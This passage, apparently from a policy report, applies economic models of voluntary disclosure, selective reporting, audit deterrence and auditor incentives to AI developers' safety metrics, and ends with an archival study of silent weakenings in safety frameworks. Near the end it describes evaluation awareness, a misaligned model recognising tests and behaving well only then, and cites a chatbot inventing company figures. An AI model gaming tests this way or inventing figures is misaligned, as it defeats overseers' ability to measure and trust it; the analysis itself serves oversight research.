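Managers also withhold information that would be inexpensive and harmless to release, which costs do not explain. In Dye's model, the manager sometimes has no information and cannot credibly show this. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no information, so some managers with bad news can stay silent.

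Let *p* be the probability that a developer has a result, with scores again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The silent developers include everyone without a result, a share 1 − *p* of the total, whose models would score 0.5 on average. They also include developers whose results fall below a threshold *t*. These make up a share *pt* and average *t*/2. Readers value silence at the weighted average of the two groups, and a developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing:

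*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

With 100 developers and *p* = 0.75, the threshold is *t* = (√0.25 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. Twenty-five developers have no result. Of the 75 that have one, a third, or 25, scored below 1/3 and hide it. So half of all developers are silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding a result. The 25 untested models average 0.5 and the 25 hidden scores average 1/6, so the silent group averages 1/3. This confirms the threshold, because a developer that scored 1/3 would get the same by publishing as by staying silent.

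The balance changes as testing becomes more common:

| Probability that a developer has a result | Threshold | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result | Share of all developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

As *p* rises, silence becomes steadily stronger evidence of a bad result. But the number of hidden results rises at first, because more developers have bad results to hide, and falls only after *p* passes 0.75. Readers also undervalue the models of developers that never ran the test, putting them at 1/3 when their true average is 1/2.

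Smith shows that developers with safer models need not publish more. In Smith's model, if scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure does not depend on their average or spread. Readers hold a developer's results to a higher standard when they already expect it to do well, so the threshold for disclosure rises with their expectations. A developer that publishes often may do so because it runs more tests.

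### Which assumptions hold for AI

Smith suggests choosing between the two models by asking what outsiders know about the reporter's information. Managers certainly know how much each division of their company earns, so if they don't publish it, that is probably because disclosure would be costly. Dye's model fits better for drug trials at a company with a secure monopoly, because investors can't predict when the results will arrive and the company has little to fear from rivals.

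Both situations occur in AI safety testing. If a developer's safety framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, readers know a result should exist and can ask what the developer would lose by publishing it. They know much less about tests the developer never promised, so Dye's model better describes cases such as the dispute over evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2.

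Claims about AI are harder to verify than claims about apples, because customers cannot see the test records. If a developer with a bad result can safely publish a false one, it need not stay silent. The US state bans on misleading statements reduce this danger mainly for claims about catastrophic risk.

Grossman uses warranties to address qualities that nobody can verify before a sale. Suppose a product is worth *b*₁ to the buyer if it works and *b*₂ if it fails. A full warranty pays *b*₁ − *b*₂ after a failure, so the buyer is equally well off either way and does not need to know how likely failure is. A monopolist can already charge the most a buyer would pay for the product with a full warranty. If it offers a weaker warranty, a rational buyer infers that the change benefits the seller at the buyer's expense and refuses the offer.

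*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI service providers have resorted to offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up sales. By Grossman's reasoning, business customers could learn something from a developer's refusal to offer one. This inference works only for losses the developer can afford to pay. A developer could not fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and most of them would not be its customers.

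### A duty to list every test

Developers in Dye's model can hide bad results because readers do not know who ran the test. A government could remove that uncertainty by making developers list every safety test they run, even where the results stay confidential. Each entry would include the test's name, the version of the AI model, the date and whether the developer had published the result. This proposal adapts the models of withheld results to AI. Securities law has a similar rule. Smith notes that Regulation S-K, which governs what listed US companies disclose, makes them reveal the presence of certain technologies but not the specifics.

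In the example with 100 developers, a list would show which 75 had run the test. Readers could then be fully sceptical of any listed developer that published no result, and unravelling would bring out the 25 hidden scores. The average valuation of the developers that had hidden their scores would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, while that of the 25 that never tested would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The list helps even when publishing is costly. If publishing costs 0.1, the list reduces the share of tested developers that withhold their result from about 44 percent to 20 percent.

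Milgrom's paper gives another argument for a list. His proof requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggests that a more realistic model would leave the buyer unsure how many facts the salesman holds. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishes the best three, those three will average about 0.9, although all 20 average about 0.5. Readers can allow for the selection if they know there were 20 tests. Otherwise, they will think the developer ran three tests and did well on all of them.

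Grossman was wary of broad disclosure duties. If buyers care about only a few specific facts, they can ask about them and draw their own conclusions from a refusal. He thought a duty could help when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. But sellers who fear lawsuits may disclose so much that buyers cannot find what matters. A developer that runs automated tests throughout training could list many thousands of results. A regulator could limit the duty to tests of released models for the dangers named in the developer's safety framework. It would then have to define a test, and developers might relabel embarrassing tests as debugging. In Grossman's argument, readers must know what to ask before they can learn from a refusal, and a short list would at least tell them that.

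A more serious objection is that the duty could discourage testing. In the example without a list, a developer that runs the test has a two-thirds chance of a score it will publish, averaging 2/3, and a one-third chance of a score it will hide, which leaves it valued at 1/3. Its expected valuation is therefore 5/9, compared with 1/3 if it does not test. With a list, its expected valuation is 1/2 whether it tests or not. Any cost of running the test would then make the developer better off not testing, and it might prefer not to learn about a danger that it would have to reveal. So a government that required a list would also need to make some tests compulsory.

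If a developer lists a test but withholds the score because publishing it would be dangerous, sceptical readers will treat the developer as if it were hiding a failure. Even the name of a test may reveal an unreleased product or an unfamiliar method of attack. Tomei and colleagues see audits as a middle way between secrecy and full publication. An auditor could read the confidential result and state publicly whether it supports the developer's claims. Someone would also have to check the list of tests against the computer logs, because a developer could still hide a result by leaving the test off the list.

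### When readers rely on AI that makes mistakes

Many people now ask a chatbot what a company has reported instead of reading the document. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper that the accounting professor Jeremy Bertomeu has presented, models how this changes a company's decision to disclose. The company always has a result. With probability *h* a human reads its report, and otherwise an AI does. Humans sometimes overlook a disclosure, while the AI never does. But if the company discloses nothing, the AI makes up a figure, drawn at random from the same distribution as genuine results, and the reader cannot tell it from a real one.

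The AI's invented figures reduce disclosure in two ways. A silent company may benefit from one that makes it look good. A company that publishes gets less credit, because readers know the AI might have invented the figure. If every reader relies on the AI, companies publish only above-average results.

The paper solves a case in which humans never overlook anything and results are spread evenly. On the scale from 0 to 1 used above, its solution becomes

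*t* = 1/2 + [1 − √(1 + 4*h*(1 − *h*))] / [4(1 − *h*)].

As *h* approaches 1, meaning nearly all readers are human, the threshold falls to 0 and unravelling becomes complete. When half of readers rely on AI, the threshold is about 0.29, and a reader who relies on AI values a company with a score of 0.9 at only about 0.68. So unravelling fails even though everyone knows the company has a result and can publish it for free.

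To test whether chatbots invent figures, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 companies, half of which had issued none, and repeated each question 100 times. The model invented a forecast in 61.5 percent of answers about the companies that had issued none, and failed to report a real forecast in 23.3 percent of answers about the others. According to the paper, AI less prone to inventing figures would bring the threshold closer to full unravelling. Researchers could repeat the test with a current model, asking for safety metrics that developers never published.

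They also compared the forecasts of 1,252 US companies before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, companies followed by at least one analyst with a technical background became less likely to issue a forecast, relative to other companies. The drop was 19.8 percent of the average probability, and the two groups had shown no significant difference in the seven quarters before the launch. This fits the model, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see who used AI. They assumed that technical analysts used it more, citing a survey in which 46 percent of workers with science and engineering degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40 percent of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. That difference is small for so large an effect, and the researchers accept that other explanations remain possible.

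The model may apply to safety metrics if customers ask chatbots which AI product is safest. A developer that published nothing could then benefit if the chatbot supplied a flattering figure. A public, machine-readable list of tests would give the chatbot something to check.

### From general predictions to a particular developer

Archival researchers could test several predictions of these models. Silence should be more common where publication costs more and where outsiders know least about what a developer has tested. If a government introduced a list, more bad results should appear. In the example without publication costs, the average published score would then fall from 2/3 to 1/2, even though no AI model had become less safe. A researcher who looked only at published scores would wrongly conclude that safety had declined.

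The models leave out some motives for honesty. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they stay quiet. AI developers also volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did in its summary of Claude Fable 5.1's results. A model that assumes developers care only about their immediate valuation will tend to overestimate how much they hide.

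A researcher also can't tell from silence alone how many developers are hiding a result. Suppose half of all developers publish no score on some test. In Dye's model, this happens when *p* = 0.75, and half of the silent developers are hiding a result. In Verrecchia's model, it happens when publishing costs 0.25, and all the silent developers are hiding one. The lowest score that anyone would publish is 1/3 in Dye's model and 1/2 in Verrecchia's, but with only a handful of developers, a researcher would have too few scores to tell the models apart.

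Accusing a particular developer of withholding results requires evidence about that developer. A test that disappears from one system card to the next is only weak evidence. Jung and Kwon describe stronger evidence. After investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may release information showing that things are less bad than they feared, which reveals that he had been withholding it. Similarly, an AI developer that responded to a public incident by releasing test results from months earlier would reveal that it had withheld them.

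## Models of chosen tests, inflated figures and deterrence by audit

A developer that publishes a score can still make it look better than it should by reporting the best of several runs, inflating the number, or training the model for that particular test. Economists and accounting researchers have modelled similar behaviour by scientists and company managers. Their models show how far readers can correct for it and how much auditing would deter it.

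### Publishing the best of several runs

Suppose a model's score on a safety test varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best score. If a single run falls below *x* with probability *F*(*x*), all ten do so with probability *F*(*x*)¹⁰. This probability reaches one half at the 93rd percentile of single runs, which for normally distributed scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The average best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, above the mean. A model whose average score is 93 would therefore typically be published with a 96.

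A reader who knows the number of runs and how much they vary can subtract the expected overstatement. Some error remains, because the best run's score depends partly on luck. The table shows the expected overstatement and the remaining error, in points, and compares them with the corresponding figures if the developer published the average of all its runs.

| Number of runs | Average overstatement by the best run | Standard error after correcting for it | Standard error of the average of all runs |
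|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A reader who doesn't know the number of runs could be off by anything from 0 to 5 points. Knowing how much scores vary between runs limits the possible error. Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API, for example, was reported with a margin of 0.73 points. If that was a 95 percent interval, the standard deviation was about 0.37 points, and picking the best of ten runs would have added less than 0.6 points. (Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this.) A standard deviation of 2 points on a score of about 95 percent implies a test of only about 120 independent answers, so choosing among runs matters most for small tests.

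The correction also assumes that every run tested an equally safe model. If the ten runs tested ten different snapshots of a model, the snapshot with the best score may really be the safest, and subtracting the full 3.1 points would be too much.

A developer might instead run the test once and publish only if the score clears a cutoff. Readers who know the cutoff can use conditional inference, which finds the true average that best explains the score, given that only passing scores are published. *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (2023) studies this kind of problem. With a cutoff of 95 and a standard deviation of 2, a published 99 needs almost no correction, as the best-fitting average is 98.9. For a published 95.5, the best-fitting average is about 88, because a model that usually scored well above 95 would seldom land so close to the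 cutoff. That estimate is very imprecise, and readers would learn far more from a second run after publication than from any correction.

### When a chosen result is the better evidence

In the table, the best of ten runs, once corrected, has a smaller error than a single run picked at random. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, work out when this is true in general. In their model, a researcher sees *k* results and shows the most favourable one to an evaluator, who decides whether to approve, for example, a new drug. The evaluator knows *k* and allows for the selection.

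Whether this selection hurts the evaluator depends on the shape of the noise. With normal noise, very lucky results are rare, so the best of many runs tends to land in a narrow range and the evaluator makes better decisions as *k* grows. With exponential noise, lucky results can be extremely high, so the best run varies more than a typical one and selection hurts the evaluator. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. Choosing the best of *k* results shifts Gumbel noise up by exactly log *k* without changing its shape, so the evaluator subtracts log *k* and is no better or worse off. The researcher has paid for the extra runs but is no more likely to win approval.

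Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection by a cutoff, by contrast, can hurt the evaluator even when the noise is normal and the cutoff is known.

Safety scores are often close to 100 percent, where the noise is not normally distributed. On a test of 200 prompts, a model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 13.4 percent chance of a perfect score in a single run, and a model that fails 2 percent of the time has a 1.8 percent chance. A perfect score therefore favours the safer model by almost 8 to 1. In the best of ten runs, the chances rise to 76 and 16 percent, and the ratio falls below 5 to 1. A perfect score is then weaker evidence of safety, even for a reader who knows about the ten runs. If none of the ten runs is perfect, that is evidence that the model is the less safe one.

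Uncertainty about *k* tends to hurt the evaluator, and with Gumbel noise it always does. With normal noise, an evaluator who thinks one run and two runs are equally likely often still does better than with a single random run, unless they were strongly inclined to approve from the start.

A secret second run does not always harm an evaluator who doesn't suspect it. If noise is symmetric and the evaluator was undecided beforehand, the second run leads to more wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful rejections, and the two effects cancel out. If noise is normally distributed, an evaluator who leans towards rejection gains from the secret run, and by the same reasoning one who leans towards approval loses. Customers who assume that a released AI model is safe until shown otherwise would therefore lose.

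*Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory test of a closely related model by the same economists. Participants playing the researcher behaved as the model predicted, but those playing the evaluator deviated significantly. Corrections that depend on shrewd readers may therefore work less well in practice.

### Inflated figures and the reader's discount

In the models so far, the developer has published a real result. In 2000 Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia instead modelled a manager who can add any amount to the true figure, at a cost that grows with the size of the addition. *Reporting Bias*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Nguyen (2015), sets out the equations.

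A firm's value *v* varies around zero with variance σ*ᵥ*². The manager sees earnings *e*, which equal *v* plus noise with variance σ*ₙ*², and reports *r* = *e* + *b*, where *b* is the bias. The manager's payoff is

*xP* − *cb*²/2,

where *P* is the share price, *c* sets the cost of bias, and *x* is how much the manager gains from a higher price. Only the manager knows *x*. Investors know its average, μ*ₓ*, and its variance, σ*ₓ*². A negative *x* means that the manager wants the price to fall, perhaps before buying shares.

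In equilibrium the price is a straight line, *P* = *βr* + *α*. An extra unit of bias raises the price by *β*, which is worth *βx* to the manager and costs *cb* at the margin, so the manager chooses *b* = *βx*/*c*. Investors anticipate this. Their response to the report is

*β* = σ*ᵥ*² / [σ*ᵥ*² + σ*ₙ*² + (*β*/*c*)²σ*ₓ*²],

and they deduct the average bias through *α* = −*β*²μ*ₓ*/*c*.

To apply this to safety metrics, let *v* be a model's true score, measured in points above or below the industry average, with a variance of 1. Assume the developer measures it exactly and that *c* = 1. If everyone knows that *x* = 1, then *β* = 1 and the developer adds 1 point. Readers subtract 1 point, so they correctly read a report of 3 as 2. The developer still has to inflate, because readers would also subtract 1 point from an honest report.

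Now keep the average motive at 1 but let its variance be 4. The equation gives *β* = 0.5. The average bias falls to half a point because developers gain less from inflating a figure that readers half ignore. Yet readers are worse off, because they can't tell whether a high report reflects a safe model or a developer eager to inflate the score, and half of their original uncertainty about the score remains. When a developer reports 3, readers now estimate the true score at only 1.25. When a candid developer reports its true score of 2, they estimate it at 0.75.

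Making motives public can therefore make reports both more inflated and more useful. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) draws the same distinction for company accounts. Bias rises when investors know more about managers' incentives, because prices then respond more to the report, and falls when investors know more about the company itself. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues used company data to estimate how uncertain investors are about managers' motives. They found little uncertainty, so in this model investors could correct for most of the bias.

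Readers' uncertainty about which result an AI developer wants probably differs by test. Almost any developer would like a high refusal rate on harmful requests, so readers can guess the direction of any bias. On a test of hacking ability, a very high score can also be unwelcome, so readers may not know whether the developer would want to raise or lower the score. They should therefore adjust it less for bias on average, but also rely on it less.

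The model also suggests why a developer might want to be audited. In advance, the option to inflate is worth *β*²(σ*ₓ*² − μ*ₓ*²)/2*c* to the manager. When everyone knows that *x* = 1, the value is −0.5, so the developer would gain from an arrangement that made inflation impossible. When the variance of *x* is 4, the value is about +0.4, and the developer would rather keep the option.

### How likely detection must be

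An audit changes the cost of a false claim from a smooth one to a gamble. Let *V* be what a developer gains from a false claim, compared with telling the truth, if nobody detects it. If someone does, the developer forfeits *V* and loses a further *L*. With a detection probability of *q*, the lie is worth

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*.

Honesty is at least as good when this is zero or less, which requires

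*q* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose a false safety claim wins contracts worth $100 million and the only penalty is a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California. Then *q* must be at least 100/101, or 99 percent, and no audit is that reliable. If customers who learned of the lie would also withdraw $149 million of other business, *L* rises to $150 million and the required probability falls to 40 percent. Another $150 million in legal liability lowers it to 25 percent. The example is invented, but it shows that a small fine deters little unless other losses come with it.

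Reputational loss has an advantage over a fixed fine because it may grow with the stakes. If exposure always costs a developer three times what the lie would have earned, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the lie, whether it is worth $1 million or $1 billion. Customers who care little about safety won't punish a false safety claim much, but they won't pay much for one either, so a developer selling to them would be tempted to lie mainly to regulators or investors.

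This calculation assumes that a developer caught lying forfeits its gain. But a developer that wins a large customer with a false claim may keep the customer after a correction. It then compares *V* with *qL*, so the required probability of detection becomes *V*/*L*. With *L* at $300 million, that is 33 percent instead of 25. With *L* at $1 million, even certain detection would not deter the lie.

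To detect a false figure, an auditor has to check it and recognise that it is false. If the auditor checks a fifth of the published figures and recognises nine out of ten false ones, *q* is 18 percent, and *L* would have to be about $456 million to deter a $100 million lie. If the auditor sometimes penalises honest developers, the incentive to be honest weakens. With *L* at $300 million and a 5 percent chance of a wrongful penalty, *q* has to rise from 25 to 29 percent. Wrongful penalties are a real danger with safety metrics, because an honest score can differ from an auditor's rerun by chance.

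*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) adds the cost of preparing a report. The paper studies software agents that justify proposals to each other, but the same arithmetic applies here. If a convincing false report costs *F* more to produce than an honest one, the paper's payoffs imply that *q* need only reach (*V* − *F*)/(*V* + *L*), although its printed inequality gives this cost the opposite sign. In the example, if an auditor demanded full transcripts and forging them cost $20 million, the required probability would fall from 25 to 20 percent.

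None of this deters a developer from publishing its best run without mentioning the others, unless a rule makes the omission an offence. An auditor who compared the published figure with the record of that run would find that they matched.

### Dividing audits among many claims

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) ask how an agency should spread its audits over many people who apply for benefits or loans. The agency announces how often it will audit each level of claim, and the applicants respond in whatever way is worst for the agency. Audits always reveal the truth in this model. The total penalty *S* includes the forfeited gain, so *S* = *V* + *L*, and the threshold for honesty is again the gain divided by the penalty. Applicants with the lowest true level, who would gain the most from lying, all make the same kind of false claim, while those above some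 level tell the truth.

Behavior changes abruptly as the audit rate rises. In one example, the highest claim yields 1 more than the truth and the penalty is 4. Everyone makes the highest claim if the agency audits less than 25 percent of such claims, and everyone is honest if it audits more. An agency that raised its audit rate from 10 to 20 percent would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that audits don't work.

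An agency with a fixed budget also needs the capacity to do more audits than it will end up doing. Suppose the same numbers apply to 40 AI models, each from a different developer, and half of the models meet some safety standard. If all 40 developers claim to meet it, ten audits cover only 25 percent of the claims, so lying is still worthwhile. An agency that can do eleven audits can credibly threaten to check more than a quarter of the claims, even if all 40 developers make them. If that threat deters false claims, only 20 developers make the claim, and the agency needs just six audits. But if its budget had covered only six from the start, all 40 could have made the claim, and lying would still have been worthwhile.

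Das and colleagues also prove that if the penalty doubles, the agency can halve the audit rate and get the same behaviour. Their model assumes so many applicants that no single one affects the overall pattern of claims. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the closest equivalent would be to treat each published figure as a separate claim. The agency must also keep auditing as promised after lying has stopped, even though the audits then find nothing.

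### What makes an auditor look hard

An auditor who expects to find nothing has little reason to pay for good tests. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem for AI safety, though its auditors look for unsafe development rather than false figures. Each auditor chooses between careful and careless work. In the paper's main example, careful work costs 1 unit more and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while careless work catches none. AI companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to skip safety precautions and develop faster, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart.

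The government might pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Alternatively, it could pay every auditor and take the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour, an arrangement Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give these profits:

| What companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
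|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always behave unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Behave safely only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always behave safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row matters most. A careful auditor makes companies behave, so the auditor catches no one and earns no bounty. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor still never collects it. Auditors therefore become careless and companies become unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful auditor keeps the payment because nothing went wrong, so careful work is profitable as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost.

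The weakness in the bottom row is that careless auditors earn more if companies behave safely regardless, so auditors become less careful until some company takes advantage. In the simulations, vigilant incentives produce many careful auditors, but some careless ones always remain. Better detection does not always improve outcomes. In one setting, the best detection rate was about 0.6, because stricter auditors also slowed down companies whose risks were worth taking.

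The published version, by Bova et al. (2024), starts with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Cutting the number of companies to about ten weakened the benefits, though cutting the auditors to about ten made no difference. This is discouraging for an industry with so few leading developers. The scheme also depends on the government finding out later what an auditor missed. To discover that a safety metric was false, somebody would have to rerun the test or inspect the auditor's files, as American regulators inspect the files of financial auditors.

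In practice, the developer usually pays the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reviews recent American proposals for licensed private verifiers, including the FRONTIER Act in Congress and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. The auditor then faces the same condition for honesty as the developer. If reporting a misstatement would cost an auditor a client worth $5 million, and being caught hiding it would cost the client plus another $20 million, the auditor has reason to report it only if the chance of being caught is at least 5/25, or 20 percent. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but a developer can still choose a different auditor next year.

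The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooks a danger must pay for the resulting harm, so it loses money if it is careless, much as it would under a vigilant incentive. But insurers care about claims for damages, so they would have little reason to check a refusal rate that was misstated by 3 percentage points if the error was unlikely to lead to a claim.

### Training for the test

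Stricter auditing may also push developers to improve their figures in ways an auditor cannot fault. Company managers who want higher earnings this quarter can misreport them or cut research spending, which accounting rules require them to deduct from earnings immediately. The earnings they report after cutting research are accurate, but the cut weakens the company.

Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, estimated how managers trade off misreporting earnings against distorting investment, using a structural model fitted to data on investment and restatements (corrections to earlier accounts). In their data, investment in intangibles such as research was about 2.5 percent lower in periods when companies misreported, so managers seem to use both methods together. They then simulated regulation so strict that misreporting stopped. Managers distorted investment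 more, reported earnings became less informative, the cost of capital rose by 0.3 percentage points and the average firm lost 5.7 percent of its value. Social welfare rose by only 0.1 percent.

In the same model, the best level of regulation for society is still stricter than the level Terry and colleagues estimated from the data, because the first restrictions reduce misreporting more than they distort investment. When the researchers removed the incentives for both kinds of manipulation, firm value rose by 2.4 percent. These results come from simulations and depend on the model's assumptions about how managers are paid and how investors learn.

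The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to train a model to pass the published test. For example, suppose a model mishandles 5 percent of harmful requests. The developer trains it on the test prompts until it mishandles only 1 percent of them, but it still mishandles 5 percent of similar requests from the public. The developer can truthfully report that the model handles 99 percent of the test prompts correctly, and an auditor with every transcript would confirm it. Staff have spent time on the test that they might have spent making the model safer in general. Such training does no harm if the test covers what users ask, since improving the score then improves the model.

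Manufacturers have designed other products to perform better during tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, and smartphones that raise their performance during common benchmarks. Evaluation awareness in AI models can have the same effect even if the developer never intended it.

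Kovařík and colleagues calculate how much this would matter. They start with even odds that a coding assistant is misaligned, and assume that a misaligned one would write insecure code 1 percent of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000, provided it behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test and behave well, it would pass all 1,000 as surely as an aligned one, so the odds would still be even, and more auditing of the test records would not change them.

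An auditor can reduce the incentive to train for a test by using prompts the developer has never seen. The gain *V* from training on the published prompts then shrinks, because that training doesn't raise the score on the new ones. Developers could still train for the general style of the test, and the auditor would need new prompts each time.

### What nobody has measured for AI

The values in these formulas are hard to obtain. Outsiders can estimate how much a score varies between runs by repeating a test on a released model, but only the developer knows how many runs it made before publishing. Nobody has measured the other main quantities for AI safety claims: the business or regulatory benefit a developer gets from a better safety metric (*V*), the reputational part of *L*, the share of false figures an AI auditor would detect, the extra cost of a careful audit over a careless one, and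 readers' uncertainty about developers' motives.

Some of these would be fairly easy to estimate. A researcher could plant known errors in a set of test records and count how many an auditor found, which would give the detection rate for errors of that kind. *V* is harder to estimate because a safer model is often also newer and more capable, and customers may be paying for the capability. An experimenter could show business customers the same model with different safety scores and ask what they would pay, although their answers might not match what they would actually spend.

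The rate at which developers would replace false reporting with training for the test may be the hardest to estimate. Terry and colleagues could estimate a similar rate for companies because many had been forced to correct their accounts, and the corrections showed when managers had misreported and what they were investing at the time. AI developers have published corrections too, but the ones described so far look like honest mistakes, so they don't show how a developer behaves when it tries to mislead.

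## Archival studies of safety documents and promises

Outsiders who cannot see a developer's test records can still collect everything it has published and compare the documents. Archival researchers have done this with safety frameworks, transparency reports and promises to governments. Most of their studies measure whether a document is complete, meaning that it includes what a reader would need to know. They reveal much less about whether it is true, meaning that its statements match what the developer measured or did. For example, a system card that covers every item on a checklist can still give the wrong scores, and an accurate changelog can omit half of the changes.

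### How developers revise their safety frameworks

Readers can hold a developer to its safety framework only if they notice when the developer changes it. For *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its revisions. Seven developers had issued new versions, 19 times in total, and Zhu traced twelve of those revisions commitment by commitment.

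A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". The coder looks for each commitment from the older version in the newer one and marks it as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Commitments found only in the newer version count as additions. The twelve revisions yielded 710 commitments. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding the wording is, what the developer will disclose or what happens after a bad result.

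The coder then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of the change. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so that change was announced. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. In one definition, it replaced a speed-up of AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" with a speed-up from "historical rates". That change was only partly announced, because DeepMind named the kind of change but not its direction. OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this, so the change was silent.

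Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes

lenient rate = silent / material changes

Suppose a developer makes 20 material changes, of which 6 are silent and 7 partly announced. The strict rate is 13/20, or 65 percent, and the lenient rate is 6/20, or 30 percent.

The real figures are almost the same. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate was 30 percent. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu left them out of both rates. If their 88 material changes counted as silent, the rates would rise to about 71 and 43 percent. The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text, because splitting one commitment into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments,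 the rates fell to 49 and 20 percent.

When developers changed existing commitments, they loosened them 75 percent of the time. Of about 540 commitments in the older versions, they weakened, removed or relocated 230, strengthened 76 and left the rest materially unchanged. They also added 173 new ones. Under the strict standard, 70 percent of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. People who write changelogs may record only the changes they set out to make, but that would not hide weakenings more often than strengthenings. Organisations may also say more about what they add than about what they loosen, which fits the pattern better. The documents cannot show whether anyone meant to hide the changes.

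Readers miss fewer changes when a developer publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions. In the one Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic did not fully announce two of them in its written summaries. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, version 3.0 in February 2026. Although its account of that revision ran to more than 14,000 words, 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard.

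California makes large developers justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Such a list would give readers a complete account of a revision, but it would not tell them whether the developer had kept the old commitments or would keep the new ones.

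### How far to trust the coding

Zhu held the hypothesis being tested, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no second person coded the documents independently. Anthropic's model Claude first coded all 710 rows. Zhu then judged 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one change. The later checks all used Claude models too, so Anthropic's models coded both Anthropic's framework and its rivals'.

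Zhu measures agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Two newer Claude models recoded a sample in which 33 changes required a choice between announced, partly announced and silent. Each agreed with Zhu about 76 percent of the time. Chance would have produced agreement of about 40 percent, so α is roughly 1 − 0.24/0.60, or 0.60. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

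Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and the finding about hidden weakenings depends on that distinction. Under the lenient standard, 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The lenient rate was also unstable, falling from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu reviewed the rows where repeated model runs had disagreed with the earlier codes.

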